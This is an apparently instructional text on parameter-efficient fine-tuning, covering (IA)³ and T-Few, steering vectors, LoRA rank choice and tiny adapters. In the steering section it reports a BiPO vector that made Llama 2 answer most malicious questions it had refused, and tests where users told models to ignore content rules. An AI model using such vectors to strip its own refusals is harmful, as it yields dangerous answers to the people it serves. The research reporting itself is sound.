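Liu and colleagues built T-Few, a complete recipe based on (IA)³. Its base model is T0, a version of T5 trained further on a large mixture of datasets rewritten as instructions with text answers. They designed the recipe on the 3-billion-parameter T0, then applied it to the 11-billion-parameter version. They tested it on nine datasets outside T0's training mixture, covering sentence completion, logical inference, pronoun resolution and word meanings, with 20 to 70 training examples per dataset.

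All of these tasks offer a fixed set of answers. The model computes a probability for each, and the highest-ranked answer counts as its prediction. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the correct answer y, so the recipe adds two terms that involve the wrong answers ŷ⁽¹⁾, ŷ⁽²⁾ and so on:

L_LM = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ)

L_UL = −(1/M) Σₙ Σₜ log(1 − p(ŷₜ⁽ⁿ⁾))

L_LN = −log [exp β(y) / (exp β(y) + Σₙ exp β(ŷ⁽ⁿ⁾))]

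Each probability is conditional on the input and the earlier tokens of the same answer. T is the length of the correct answer, M is the total length of the wrong ones, and β is an answer's average log-probability per token. The second term, the unlikelihood loss, makes wrong answers less probable.

The third term corrects for answer length by averaging over tokens. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.25, while a five-token answer with 0.7 per token has only 0.17, so ranking by total probability favours the short answer even though the long one has the higher average. The recipe adds the three losses without weighting them, because a few dozen examples are too few to tune the weights. With (IA)³ on the smaller T0, either extra term alone gave an average accuracy of 64.1%, and both together gave 64.6%.

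Also pretraining the vectors, for 100,000 steps on the mixture used to train T0, raised the average to 65.8%. Training on a new task then takes 1,000 steps of 8 examples each. The learning rate rises to 0.003 over the first 60 steps, then falls steadily to zero. These settings are the same for every task.

On the larger T0, the full recipe scored 72.4%. Accuracy fell to 70.8% without the pretraining, 68.3% without the two extra losses, and 69.7% with neither. Pretraining the vectors helped only when combined with the extra losses, unless the difference is noise.

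In the comparison on the smaller T0, only (IA)³ beat full fine-tuning, averaging 64.6% against 63.3%. LoRA averaged 62.8% with 17 times as many parameters as (IA)³, and a 100-vector soft prompt averaged 47.7%. The lead over LoRA is small compared with the variation in LoRA's scores, which differed by five points or more on several datasets depending on the choice of training examples.

### Results and costs in 2022

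The main comparison was with GPT-3, which had the examples in its input:

| Method | Accuracy | Operations per prediction | Stored per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Few (T0, 11 billion parameters) | 72.4% | 1.1 × 10¹² | 4.2 MB |
| T0 without examples | 66.9% | 1.1 × 10¹² | nothing |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 66.6% | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 16 kB |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters | 60.3% | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 16 kB |

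Training for one task took half an hour on a single A100 chip and cost about $2. This excludes the cost of pretraining the vectors, which is done only once and took about a day on four chips, or roughly $400 at the same price.

T-Few also did well on RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks with 50 training examples each and hidden test answers. It scored 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for the human baseline, 69.6% for the next-best method and 62.7% for GPT-3. RAFT is a better test than the nine datasets, because Liu and colleagues had used those to design the recipe. They did have to drop the unlikelihood loss for one task with 77 categories, because it took too much memory. Humans still did better on four of the tasks, with the largest gap (72.2% to 58.6%) in recognising hate speech in tweets.

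GPT-3 uses about 1,270 times as much compute per prediction as T0, for three reasons. It has 16 times as many parameters. T0 runs each token through only one of its two stacks, which halves the compute per parameter. With a typical 41 examples in the input, GPT-3 also processes 4,121 tokens per prediction instead of 103, or 40 times as many.

A server can avoid most of that last factor by storing the examples' keys and values, as it can for a soft prompt. T-Few's advantage then falls to a factor of about 32, all of which comes from using a smaller model of a different design. Without stored keys and values, training T-Few takes as much computation as about 20 GPT-3 predictions. With them, T-Few's savings offset its training computation after roughly 750 predictions.

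In the example model, storing the keys and values for 41 examples of 98 tokens each would take about 530 MB at two bytes per number, while a set of (IA)³ vectors takes about 1 MB.

The accuracy comparison has a similar weakness, because T0 was already good at this kind of task. Liu and colleagues report 66.9% for T0 before any training on the new tasks, although their scores for the individual datasets average 62.5%. Both figures are close to GPT-3's 66.6%. GPT-3 had no comparable training on instructions, yet it scored higher on two of the datasets, including HellaSwag (79.3% to 67.1%), which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text.

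The experiments also couldn't compare training with in-context learning on the same model, because T0 got worse with examples in its input. They show that a small model trained with little compute could beat a much larger one from 2020 at choosing between given answers. Newer models are usually instruction-trained and can also use examples in context, so that result is weak evidence about which approach works better on them.

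### Later tests on generated answers

Liu and colleagues tested only classification and left tasks where the model writes its own answer to future work. Lialin and colleagues later averaged results from three comprehension tasks and one summarisation task, and (IA)³ did badly:

| T5 size | (IA)³ | LoRA, query and value matrices | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 55.1 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
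| 3 billion | 41.8 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| 11 billion | 61.1 | 76.2 | 73.3 |

The training settings probably explain some of this gap. The highest learning rate tested was 0.001, a third of the rate in T-Few, and some runs lasted only about 100 steps. The runs also started from T5 instead of T0. A 13-point drop in score when the model gets four times larger suggests that training failed, so it is weak evidence about what scaling activations can express. Still, LoRA did well under the same conditions, which matters to someone who can't do much hyperparameter tuning.

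Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, tested (IA)³ by training a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters through reinforcement learning. The model wrote out solutions to mathematics problems and got a reward when the final answer was correct. Before training, it averaged 40.5% on six sets of problems. Full fine-tuning raised this average to 44.9% and LoRA raised it to 42.5%, but (IA)³ lowered it to 22.3%.

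They conclude that scaling vectors are too limited for this kind of training. But the vectors start at one, which leaves the model unchanged, so if they were merely too limited, the score should have stayed near 40.5%. Training only the scale factors in the model's normalisation steps, which is also a form of scaling, gave 41.8%. Every method used a learning rate of 0.00001 for 1,024 steps. If the optimizer was Adam, each entry in the vectors could have moved by only about 1%, so a fault in the setup is at least as plausible an explanation as a limit of the method.

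Scaling may suit reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues tracked two bad behaviours, repetition and flattery, through further training and found that training on example answers changed the internal patterns behind them, while training on rewards mostly changed how strongly the model used existing patterns. Nobody seems to have tested this idea using (IA)³ with a properly tuned learning rate.

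Scaling may be more useful when combined with other changes. DoRA, which adds a learned scale to a low-rank adapter, scored 46.6% in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, the highest of any method. On a 7-billion-parameter model, its lead over plain LoRA shrank to 0.2 points. Hugging Face's *IA3* documentation still recommends (IA)³ on its own when having the smallest possible module matters most. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that when training data is scarce, adding a trained offset to activations consistently improved performance more than scaling them.

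## Finding and adding a steering vector

A steering vector adds a fixed amount to the residual stream, so it can introduce a feature that the input didn't activate. A scaling vector can't, because multiplying an activation of zero leaves it at zero. A developer can often compute a steering vector by running a few hundred examples through the frozen model and subtracting the activations of one group from those of another.

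This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that an activation further along that direction expresses more of the concept. If the hypothesis holds, subtracting one activation from another that differs only in the concept gives the concept's direction.

### The procedure

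The steps below follow contrastive activation addition, which *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced. Suppose a developer wants a model to admit uncertainty more often.

1. Write a few hundred multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the target behaviour and the other shows the opposite. For example: "Will it rain here a month from today? (A) I can't know that. (B) Yes, it will." Make two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of each answer. The target answer should be (A) about half of the time, or the vector will partly capture the difference between the letters.
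2. Run both copies through the frozen model and record the residual stream at the answer letter in every layer.
3. For each layer, subtract the mean activation for the opposite answers from the mean for the target answers. The result is the steering vector v.
4. Choose a layer by trying the candidates on questions kept aside for validation.
5. Choose a strength c, again on validation questions. A negative strength should produce the opposite behaviour.
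6. Choose the token positions, and add cv to the residual stream there whenever the model runs.

With made-up activations of three numbers and three pairs of prompts, the subtraction looks like this:

| Pair | Target answer | Opposite answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 5) | (0, 1, 4) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 2) | (3, −1, −1) |
| 3 | (1, 2, 3) | (0, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 0) |
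| Mean | (2, 1, 3) | (0, 1, 3) | (2, 0, 0) |

The differences vary because each pair also differs in ways unrelated to uncertainty. These unrelated differences cancel out over the three pairs, leaving v = (2, 0, 0), whereas the first pair alone would have given (2, 0, 1). If a token's activation is (1, 2, 2), steering with c = 0.5 changes it to (2, 2, 2), and steering with c = −0.5 changes it to (0, 2, 2).

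The best layer is usually somewhere in the middle, but it isn't safe to pick the middle layer without testing. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tried every layer of two chat models and chose layer 13 of 32 for Meta's Llama 2 7B. On Google's Gemma-2-2B, however, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports almost no useful effect at the middle layer for any of the concept families it compared there.

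The layer where a concept is easiest to detect can be the wrong place to steer. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used a vector to change which of two tasks a model chose. Steering worked best at layer 23, while a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, generalised best at layer 32. A concept may be easy to detect late in the network, where few layers remain to act on it.

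A strength of 1 means little by itself, because vectors and residual streams vary in length. The length of the added vector as a fraction of the stream's typical length is more informative. In the example, the token's activation has length 3 and v has length 2, so a strength of c = 0.5 adds a vector a third as long as the activation.

The same strength can also have different effects on different inputs. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) attributes this to contrastive addition, which adds the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present. A token at (4, 2, 2) is shifted as far as one at (1, 2, 2), though it may not need any shift.

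There is no standard choice of which token positions to steer. Contrastive activation addition originally steered every position after the prompt, while Tan and colleagues steered only the last position. This makes results from different papers hard to compare, even when the vectors come from the same procedure.

### Origins

The first steering vectors for language models were trained by gradient descent. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used it to find a vector that made a frozen GPT-2 produce one chosen sentence. This worked almost perfectly, but each sentence needed its own training run.

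*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) computed a steering vector without training, by taking the difference between the activations for a single pair of prompts. Contrastive activation addition then used hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. Also in 2023, Zou and colleagues published a method that finds the direction along which the differences between many activations vary most.

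### Training the vector

A computed vector doesn't always represent the behaviour its developer intended. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, tested a wealth-seeking vector on Llama 2 with a question about whether to keep buried gold or report it. They appended the letter of the answer that keeps the gold and added the vector at every step of generation. The model still recommended against keeping it. The activation at the answer letter evidently didn't represent the behaviour in that answer well.

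Training avoids this problem by judging the vector on the responses it produces. With x as the prompt and y as a desired response, the simplest objective is

minimise over v: −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁, with h ← h + v)

This is the ordinary language-modelling loss, with v as the only trainable parameter. *How to get the best and fairest performance out of your ASR* (2026) trained steering vectors for speech recognition models, starting from zero, and 500 steps were more than enough. The learning rate has to suit the size of the model's activations. One model needed 0.05, and another, with smaller activations, needed 0.001.

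Cao and colleagues also used responses that the model should avoid. Their method, bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), takes a question q with a target response r⁺ and an opposite response r⁻. At each step it picks d = +1 or d = −1 at random and minimises

−log σ( dβ [ log p(r⁺ | q, dv) / p(r⁺ | q) − log p(r⁻ | q, dv) / p(r⁻ | q) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that controls how far the steered model may move from the original. Each fraction compares the steered model with the unsteered one. When d = +1, the loss falls as the vector makes r⁺ relatively more likely. When d = −1, the model runs with −v and the preference is reversed, so one vector learns to work in both directions.

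A BiPO vector made Llama 2 7B answer 73% of a set of malicious questions. The model answered none of them when unsteered or when steered with vectors computed by subtraction.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, argue that staying close to the original model is a handicap when the desired behaviour is unusual, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in answers about programming. Their method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the comparison. For a steered response yᶜ and an ordinary response y, it increases

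Δ⁺ = (β⁺ / |yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, steered) − (1 / |y|) log p(y | x, steered)

The divisions correct for response length, and the weight β⁺ is larger when the original model finds the steered response unlikely. A matching term trains the vector for suppression. For this term, RePS prefers the ordinary response and removes the part of the activation that lies along v:

h ← h − [max(0, h·v) / ‖v‖²] v

With v = (2, 0, 0), this changes (4, 2, 2) to (0, 2, 2) and leaves (−1, 2, 2) unchanged. It removes only as much of the concept as is present, unlike subtracting a fixed vector.

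RePS also picks a random strength at each training step, which made training much more stable. The alternative is to train the strength. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, write the added vector as αv and train α and v together, which removes the need to search for a strength afterwards. They worked out how the settings should change with the model's width n:

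- v starts with random entries of size about 1/√n, and α starts at a constant times √n.
- The learning rate for v should shrink in proportion to 1/√n and the one for α should grow in proportion to √n, so their product stays constant.

In the example model, √n is 64, so the entries of v start at about 1/64 and α starts at 64 times the constant. The entries of αv therefore start at about the size of the constant. In their experiments, the best results came with a constant above 1 and a higher learning rate for α than for v.

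Bao and colleagues also found that a trained vector can work when added only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. It affects later tokens only through their attention to those four positions, which makes the method similar to a prefix. A vector that works when added to every token can't simply be reused at these four, because the best direction is different.

The amount of data needed to train a vector depends on what the vector should do. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) showed that vectors trained on a single example can control safety-relevant behaviour. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a vector of 2,048 numbers on 48,000 examples of a numerical task. The vector worked on new inputs of the same kind but failed on inputs in a different form, such as numbers written as English words.

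### How steering compares with prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing steering with the alternatives. It has 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees", for each of four layers in two Gemma-2 models. Each concept comes with 144 training examples, half of which contain the concept. The steered model must follow ordinary instructions while working the concept into its answers.

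Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it's fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3 / (1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a single zero makes the overall score zero. For each concept, a steering method's strength was selected from 14 options using five instructions, then tested on five others.

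AxBench also tests detection, or how well a method identifies texts that contain the concept. It measures this as the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a low-rank edit of activations | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | – |
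| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| Vector trained for detection and steering | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Vector from difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Zou and colleagues' method | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe used as a vector | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Vector trained for steering at fixed strength | 0.026 | 0.912 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into thousands of features without a preset list of concepts. Some researchers have objected to its poor result on AxBench. Bao and colleagues cite later work that selected the features more carefully and scored 0.546 on one of the layers where AxBench reported 0.191. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

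The difference of means detected concepts better than any other method in the table but steered poorly. A direction can separate texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, even if later layers don't use that direction to produce the concept. This weakens the simplest form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which the same direction works for both detecting and steering.

The concepts probably favour prompting, because they came from automatically written labels, which tend to describe particular words or topics. An instruction-trained model can easily follow a request to mention a topic such as apple trees.

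The last row of the table says more about the training than about trained vectors in general. The same objective did far better once the RePS team varied the strength during training and tuned the other settings:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Trained, fixed strength | 0.072 | 0.024 | – |
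| Trained, varied strength | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | – |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Four prompt tokens, trained strength, preference objective | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

By 2026, trained vectors were ahead of prompting on two of these three models. On the larger Gemma-3-27B, which Bao and colleagues didn't test, prompting scored higher than RePS (1.547 against 1.269). RePS vectors also beat rank-4 LoRA modules on that model, although the RePS team had limited computing resources for tuning either method.

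BiPO did badly on AxBench, although it had done well in tests by its designers, Cao and colleagues. AxBench's concepts are stranger than the personas they used, which fits the argument about staying close to the original model. This difference in results also fits the complaint in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that researchers mostly evaluate steering methods on datasets made for those methods.

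Steering has a clearer advantage when users try to override a rule. The RePS paper tested models on 20 rules, such as a ban on some kind of content, while users told the models to ignore them. On Gemma-3-27B, suppression by a RePS vector scored 0.734. A written rule scored 0.275 when placed before the user's message and 0.135 when placed after it. Larger models were worse at keeping to written rules because they were better at following the user's instruction to break them. Without such attacks, the written instruction suppressed concepts better than the vector.

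### Inputs where steering fails or reverses

A steering vector can work on average but still push some inputs the wrong way. Tan and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets about behaviour and personality. For each question, they measured how strongly the model favoured the target answer with the vector added at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. A positive slope means the vector works, and a negative slope means it has the opposite effect.

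The slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in several, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering.

Part of the variation came from irrelevant features of the format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data, but some vectors still worked much better when the target answer was (A), and others when it was (B). Balancing removes a letter's average contribution to the vector, but it can't make the model respond equally to the vector whichever letter marks the target answer.

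In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by changing the prompts, comparing seven ways of writing them. All seven types worked on average but often had the reverse effect on individual inputs, and none was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions depending on the prompt type. If each behaviour had a single direction, all seven types should have given roughly the same one.

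Two measurements on the training activations help to predict which behaviours will respond:

- One is how well the differences between pairs agree in direction. In the worked example, their cosine similarities with the mean difference are 0.89, 0.90 and 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Higher agreement predicts more reliable steering.
- The other is how cleanly the target and opposite activations separate along the vector. If the two groups overlap, adding the vector can't reliably move an activation from one to the other.

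Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that steering fails when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence is correlational and comes from 36 datasets and one model, Llama 2 7B.

The size of the gap between the two groups is much less useful. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no relationship between gap size and steering quality across 50 behaviours. This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, because widely scattered groups can overlap even when the gap between them is large. A vector's length does predict harm. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, it had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how much steering changed the model's output on unrelated prompts.

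The problem persists in newer models and with other methods. *Steering off Course* tested three related methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that their effectiveness varied substantially. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) computed 36 vectors from prompts that asked for a particular style, then used them for writing summaries and emails, where the traits appeared much more weakly.

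The same study combined up to four vectors and found that as it added more, the text expressed the traits less well and became less coherent. Cao and colleagues had reported that two of their vectors could strengthen each other, but they tested only a few pairs, including closely related traits such as seeking power and seeking wealth.

Changing the system prompt can also weaken a vector's effect. Tan and colleagues found that vectors transferred better between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both. This is awkward when the goal of steering is to produce behaviour the model doesn't normally show.

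### Strength and coherence

In AxBench, increasing the steering strength always made models worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, it eventually also made the concept less present.

The normalisation step in each block explains part of this. With v = (2, 0, 0) and c = 5, steering changes the activation (1, 2, 2) to (11, 2, 2). Rescaled to length one, the original activation is (0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and the steered one is (0.97, 0.18, 0.18). Steering changed only the first number, but the next block receives values for the other two that are almost three quarters smaller. If those two numbers represent what the user asked about, the model loses much of its information about the question.

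Rotating the activation towards v keeps its length constant but still replaces other information. In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) rotated activations while training a small model on school mathematics. A slight rotation helped, but a complete one reduced accuracy to 0%.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure the trade-off by separating preference from utility. Preference is the tendency towards the target concept, and utility is the ability to produce a valid answer of either kind. For a request to review a restaurant, they take a positive review A⁺ and a matching negative review A⁻, and compute

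preference = log [ P(A⁺) / P(A⁻) ]

utility = log [ (P(A⁺) + P(A⁻)) / (1 − P(A⁺) − P(A⁻)) ]

Suppose the unsteered model gives the positive review a probability of 0.30 and the negative review 0.10, and steering lowers these to 0.18 and 0.02. Preference rises from 1.10 to 2.20 even though the positive review becomes less likely, because the negative review's probability falls by a larger factor. Utility falls from −0.41 to −1.39 because the lost probability goes to other outputs.

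As the strength moved away from zero, preference at first changed linearly, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero and fell in both directions. Xu and colleagues found similar curves when they scaled up LoRA modules and direct weight changes, so the trade-off isn't specific to steering vectors.

They explain the curves by assuming that normal activations lie close to a curved surface within the space of all possible activations, and that later layers only work well near it. A small step along v stays close to the surface, while a large one leaves it. If D(c) is a factor that shrinks with distance from the surface, then

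preference = (a₁c + a₂) D(c) + a₃

utility = a₄ D(c) + a₅

These formulas fit the measured curves closely, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. This support is weaker than it seems, because D alone has six adjustable constants and many smooth curves would fit. The utility measure is also crude, because it counts every answer other than the chosen pair as a failure, including good ones.

The analysis did lead to a better training objective, called SPLIT. It trains on both reviews to protect utility, and adds a penalty whenever the preference is below a chosen margin θ:

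loss = λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻ + γ max(0, θ − (L⁻ − L⁺))

L⁺ and L⁻ are the language-modelling losses on the two reviews, so L⁻ − L⁺ is the preference defined above. The other symbols are constant weights. On ten AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-9B, SPLIT vectors scored 1.65 overall, compared with 1.56 for RePS and 1.06 for a difference of means.

Fluent text can hide a serious loss of ability. Bao and colleagues steered models towards unrelated concepts while they solved arithmetic word problems, and measured the percentage of correct answers:

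| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Prompting | 61.0 | 88.6 | 93.4 |
| Trained vector at every token | 10.7 | 8.6 | 6.6 |
| Trained vector at four prompt tokens | 50.5 | 68.4 | 78.2 |

On the Gemma models, the four-token vectors kept more accuracy partly because they steered less on these long prompts than the vectors applied everywhere. On Qwen2.5-32B, they had both higher accuracy and higher steering scores. Prompting beat both kinds of vector in accuracy and steering on all three models.

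Cao and colleagues had found almost no damage: accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stayed between 45.4% and 46.0% at strengths of ±1. Their vectors may have disturbed the model less, but the type of test also matters. A multiple-choice answer requires one correct token, while a written solution requires hundreds, and each disturbed step affects the next. In Bao and colleagues' experiments, multiple-choice accuracy fell much less than arithmetic accuracy.

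### Recognising the failures

Most of these failures look like success if the developer checks only the average score on the questions used to build the vector.

| Failure | How it shows in the outputs | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer | Little changes until the text breaks down | Try several layers on validation data |
| Vector depends on the answer format | Multiple-choice answers change, but free text doesn't | Swap the letters and generate open-ended answers |
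| Reversal | Some answers show less of the behaviour while the average rises | Measure the slope for each input |
| Effect of any disturbance | The behaviour changes, but so does much else | Add a random vector of the same length |
| Too much strength | Repetition, broken sentences, ignored instructions | Rate concept, instruction-following and fluency separately at several strengths |
| Hidden loss of ability | Fluent answers with faulty reasoning | Test on problems that need written-out solutions |
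| Poor transfer | The effect fades in a new task or under a new system prompt | Test with the prompts that real users will send |

In the preference experiment, the steering vector passed the random-vector check because it changed the model's choices, while a random vector of the same length had no effect.

Testing a vector usually takes more computation than finding it. Finding one by subtraction takes a few hundred forward passes. Selecting and testing the strength for one AxBench concept involves trying 14 strengths on 10 instructions, which means generating 140 answers of up to 128 tokens each. Any test for lost abilities adds to this.

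## How many trained parameters a task needs

For the example model, a steering vector has 4,096 parameters, while rank-8 LoRA on all the matrices has about 21 million. The number of trained parameters a task needs depends on the task, the frozen model and the kind of training. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) measured this number for a range of early language models in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*.

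### Training in a random subspace

They write the adapted weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ holds the D pretrained weights, z is a vector of d trained numbers, and P is a random matrix with D rows and d columns that never changes. Training starts at z = 0, which is the pretrained model, and adjusts only z. Suppose a model has three weights, θ₀ = (0.5, −1, 2), and d is 1, with P = (1, −1, 0.5). Training can move all three weights, but only along one line. Setting z to 0.2, for instance, gives (0.7, −1.2, 2.1).

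A task's intrinsic dimension for a given model is the smallest number of trained parameters, d, that achieves at least 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. It is found by repeating the training with different values of d. With d = 1,000, an ordinary random matrix for RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model, would take up 1.42 TB, so Aghajanyan and colleagues used a structured random transform that needs almost no storage.

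RoBERTa-Large reached the threshold with 207 trained parameters on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, with about 3,700 training examples. It needed 774 on a similar task with 363,000 pairs of questions. BERT-Base, which is smaller and older, needed 1,608 and 8,030 on the same two tasks. Intrinsic dimension fell steadily as a RoBERTa model was pretrained, and larger models generally had lower values. These parameter counts are upper limits, because well-chosen directions could require fewer parameters than random ones.

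The threshold is 90% of full fine-tuning's score, not 90% of its improvement, so it is easier to reach than it sounds. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the threshold is 76.5%. On a yes-or-no task where always giving the more common answer scores 67%, reaching 76.5% requires only about half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. The result shows that training a few hundred parameters can achieve a good part of that improvement, but not that it can replace full fine-tuning.

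### Sizing a low-rank adapter

Thinking Machines tested when LoRA stops matching full fine-tuning. They trained adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using instruction-following and reasoning datasets, and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. High-rank adapters had almost the same learning curves as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first but then learned more slowly, and the slowdown came sooner at lower ranks. The researchers measured loss on text, so scores on a particular task could behave differently.

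Their explanation compares the information in the data with the capacity of the adapter. Earlier experiments found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter if they train for long enough. For the data, the total loss during the first pass gives an upper limit on the number of bits needed to memorise it, and this is usually around 1 bit per token. For the example model, with LoRA on all seven matrices in every layer, the estimate works out as follows:

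| Rank | Trained parameters | Capacity in bits, or in tokens at 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million | 5.2 million |
| 4 | 10.5 million | 21 million |
| 8 | 21 million | 42 million |
| 64 | 168 million | 336 million |
| 256 | 671 million | 1.3 billion |

Baseten (2025), a company that hosts AI models, trained adapters to write up clinical notes. With 30,000 examples of about 1,000 output tokens each, or 30 million tokens, ranks 1 and 4 did worse than full fine-tuning, while rank 8 and above matched it. The estimates in the table also place the boundary between ranks 4 and 8. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the estimates are for memorising every word and Baseten's model may not have the same dimensions as the example model.

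At the other extreme, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) included training on about 20 billion tokens of programming and mathematics text, about 15 times the estimated capacity of a rank-256 adapter. Thinking Machines cite this work as evidence that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning when training resembles pretraining.

The choice of matrices can matter more than the rank. On Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices did worse than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices, although each had about 250 million parameters. Adapting both kinds was no better than adapting the feed-forward matrices alone. Many developers still adapt only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues originally recommended.

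The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit to 14 models gave a factor of 9.8, and the factor seems to be closer to 15 for runs of under about 100 steps. The best LoRA learning rate hardly depends on the rank r, changing by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, because LoRA divides the product BA by r. BA is a sum of r rank-1 matrices that all start with the same expected update, so dividing by r gives an average whose expected size is the same at any rank.

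Large batches also hurt LoRA more than they hurt full fine-tuning. Raising the rank doesn't fix this, but both methods did best with small batches.

### Why reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters

Developers now train most reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each correct one gets a reward of 1. The most common algorithm, GRPO, then weights solution i by

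Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and makes solutions with positive weights more likely. If one of four solutions is correct, its weight is 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all four are wrong, or all four are right, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, so each one provides only about one bit of information about what the reward favours. A supervised example can provide about one bit per token. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, about 10,000 problems with 32 solutions each provided at most 320,000 bits, far less than a rank-1 adapter can hold, and rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

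Yin and colleagues got a different result in the experiments where (IA)³ did so badly. Rank-1 LoRA left the model's average score unchanged at 40.5%, while rank 16 raised it to 43.9% and rank 32 to 42.5%. VeRA, which trains only scaling vectors around frozen random matrices, reached 40.7%. They conclude that reinforcement learning needs a minimum number of trained parameters. But as with (IA)³, the learning rate may explain the poor results, since they tried only lower alternatives for LoRA. The drop from rank 16 to rank 32 also suggests that differences of a point or two are mostly noise.

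Training more parameters can lower accuracy. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3 8B on very hard mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.3% at ranks 1 and 4 and 73.1% at rank 64, but only 4.7% at rank 128 and 2.3% at rank 256. In the adapters that collapsed, most of the change was concentrated in a few directions, which suggests that the cause was unstable training rather than a lack of capacity. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse in their setup. For reinforcement learning, a low rank with a proper search for the learning rate is a sensible place to start.

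### Thirteen parameters

Even rank-1 LoRA has millions of parameters on a large model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, wanted to go much lower, so they designed TinyLoRA:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits a matrix into directions ordered by how strongly it acts along them. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest directions. Each P is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, and training changes only the numbers in v. The example model has 224 matrices to adapt, so training one number per matrix would take 224 numbers. Sharing v between matrices can reduce this to a single number for the whole model.

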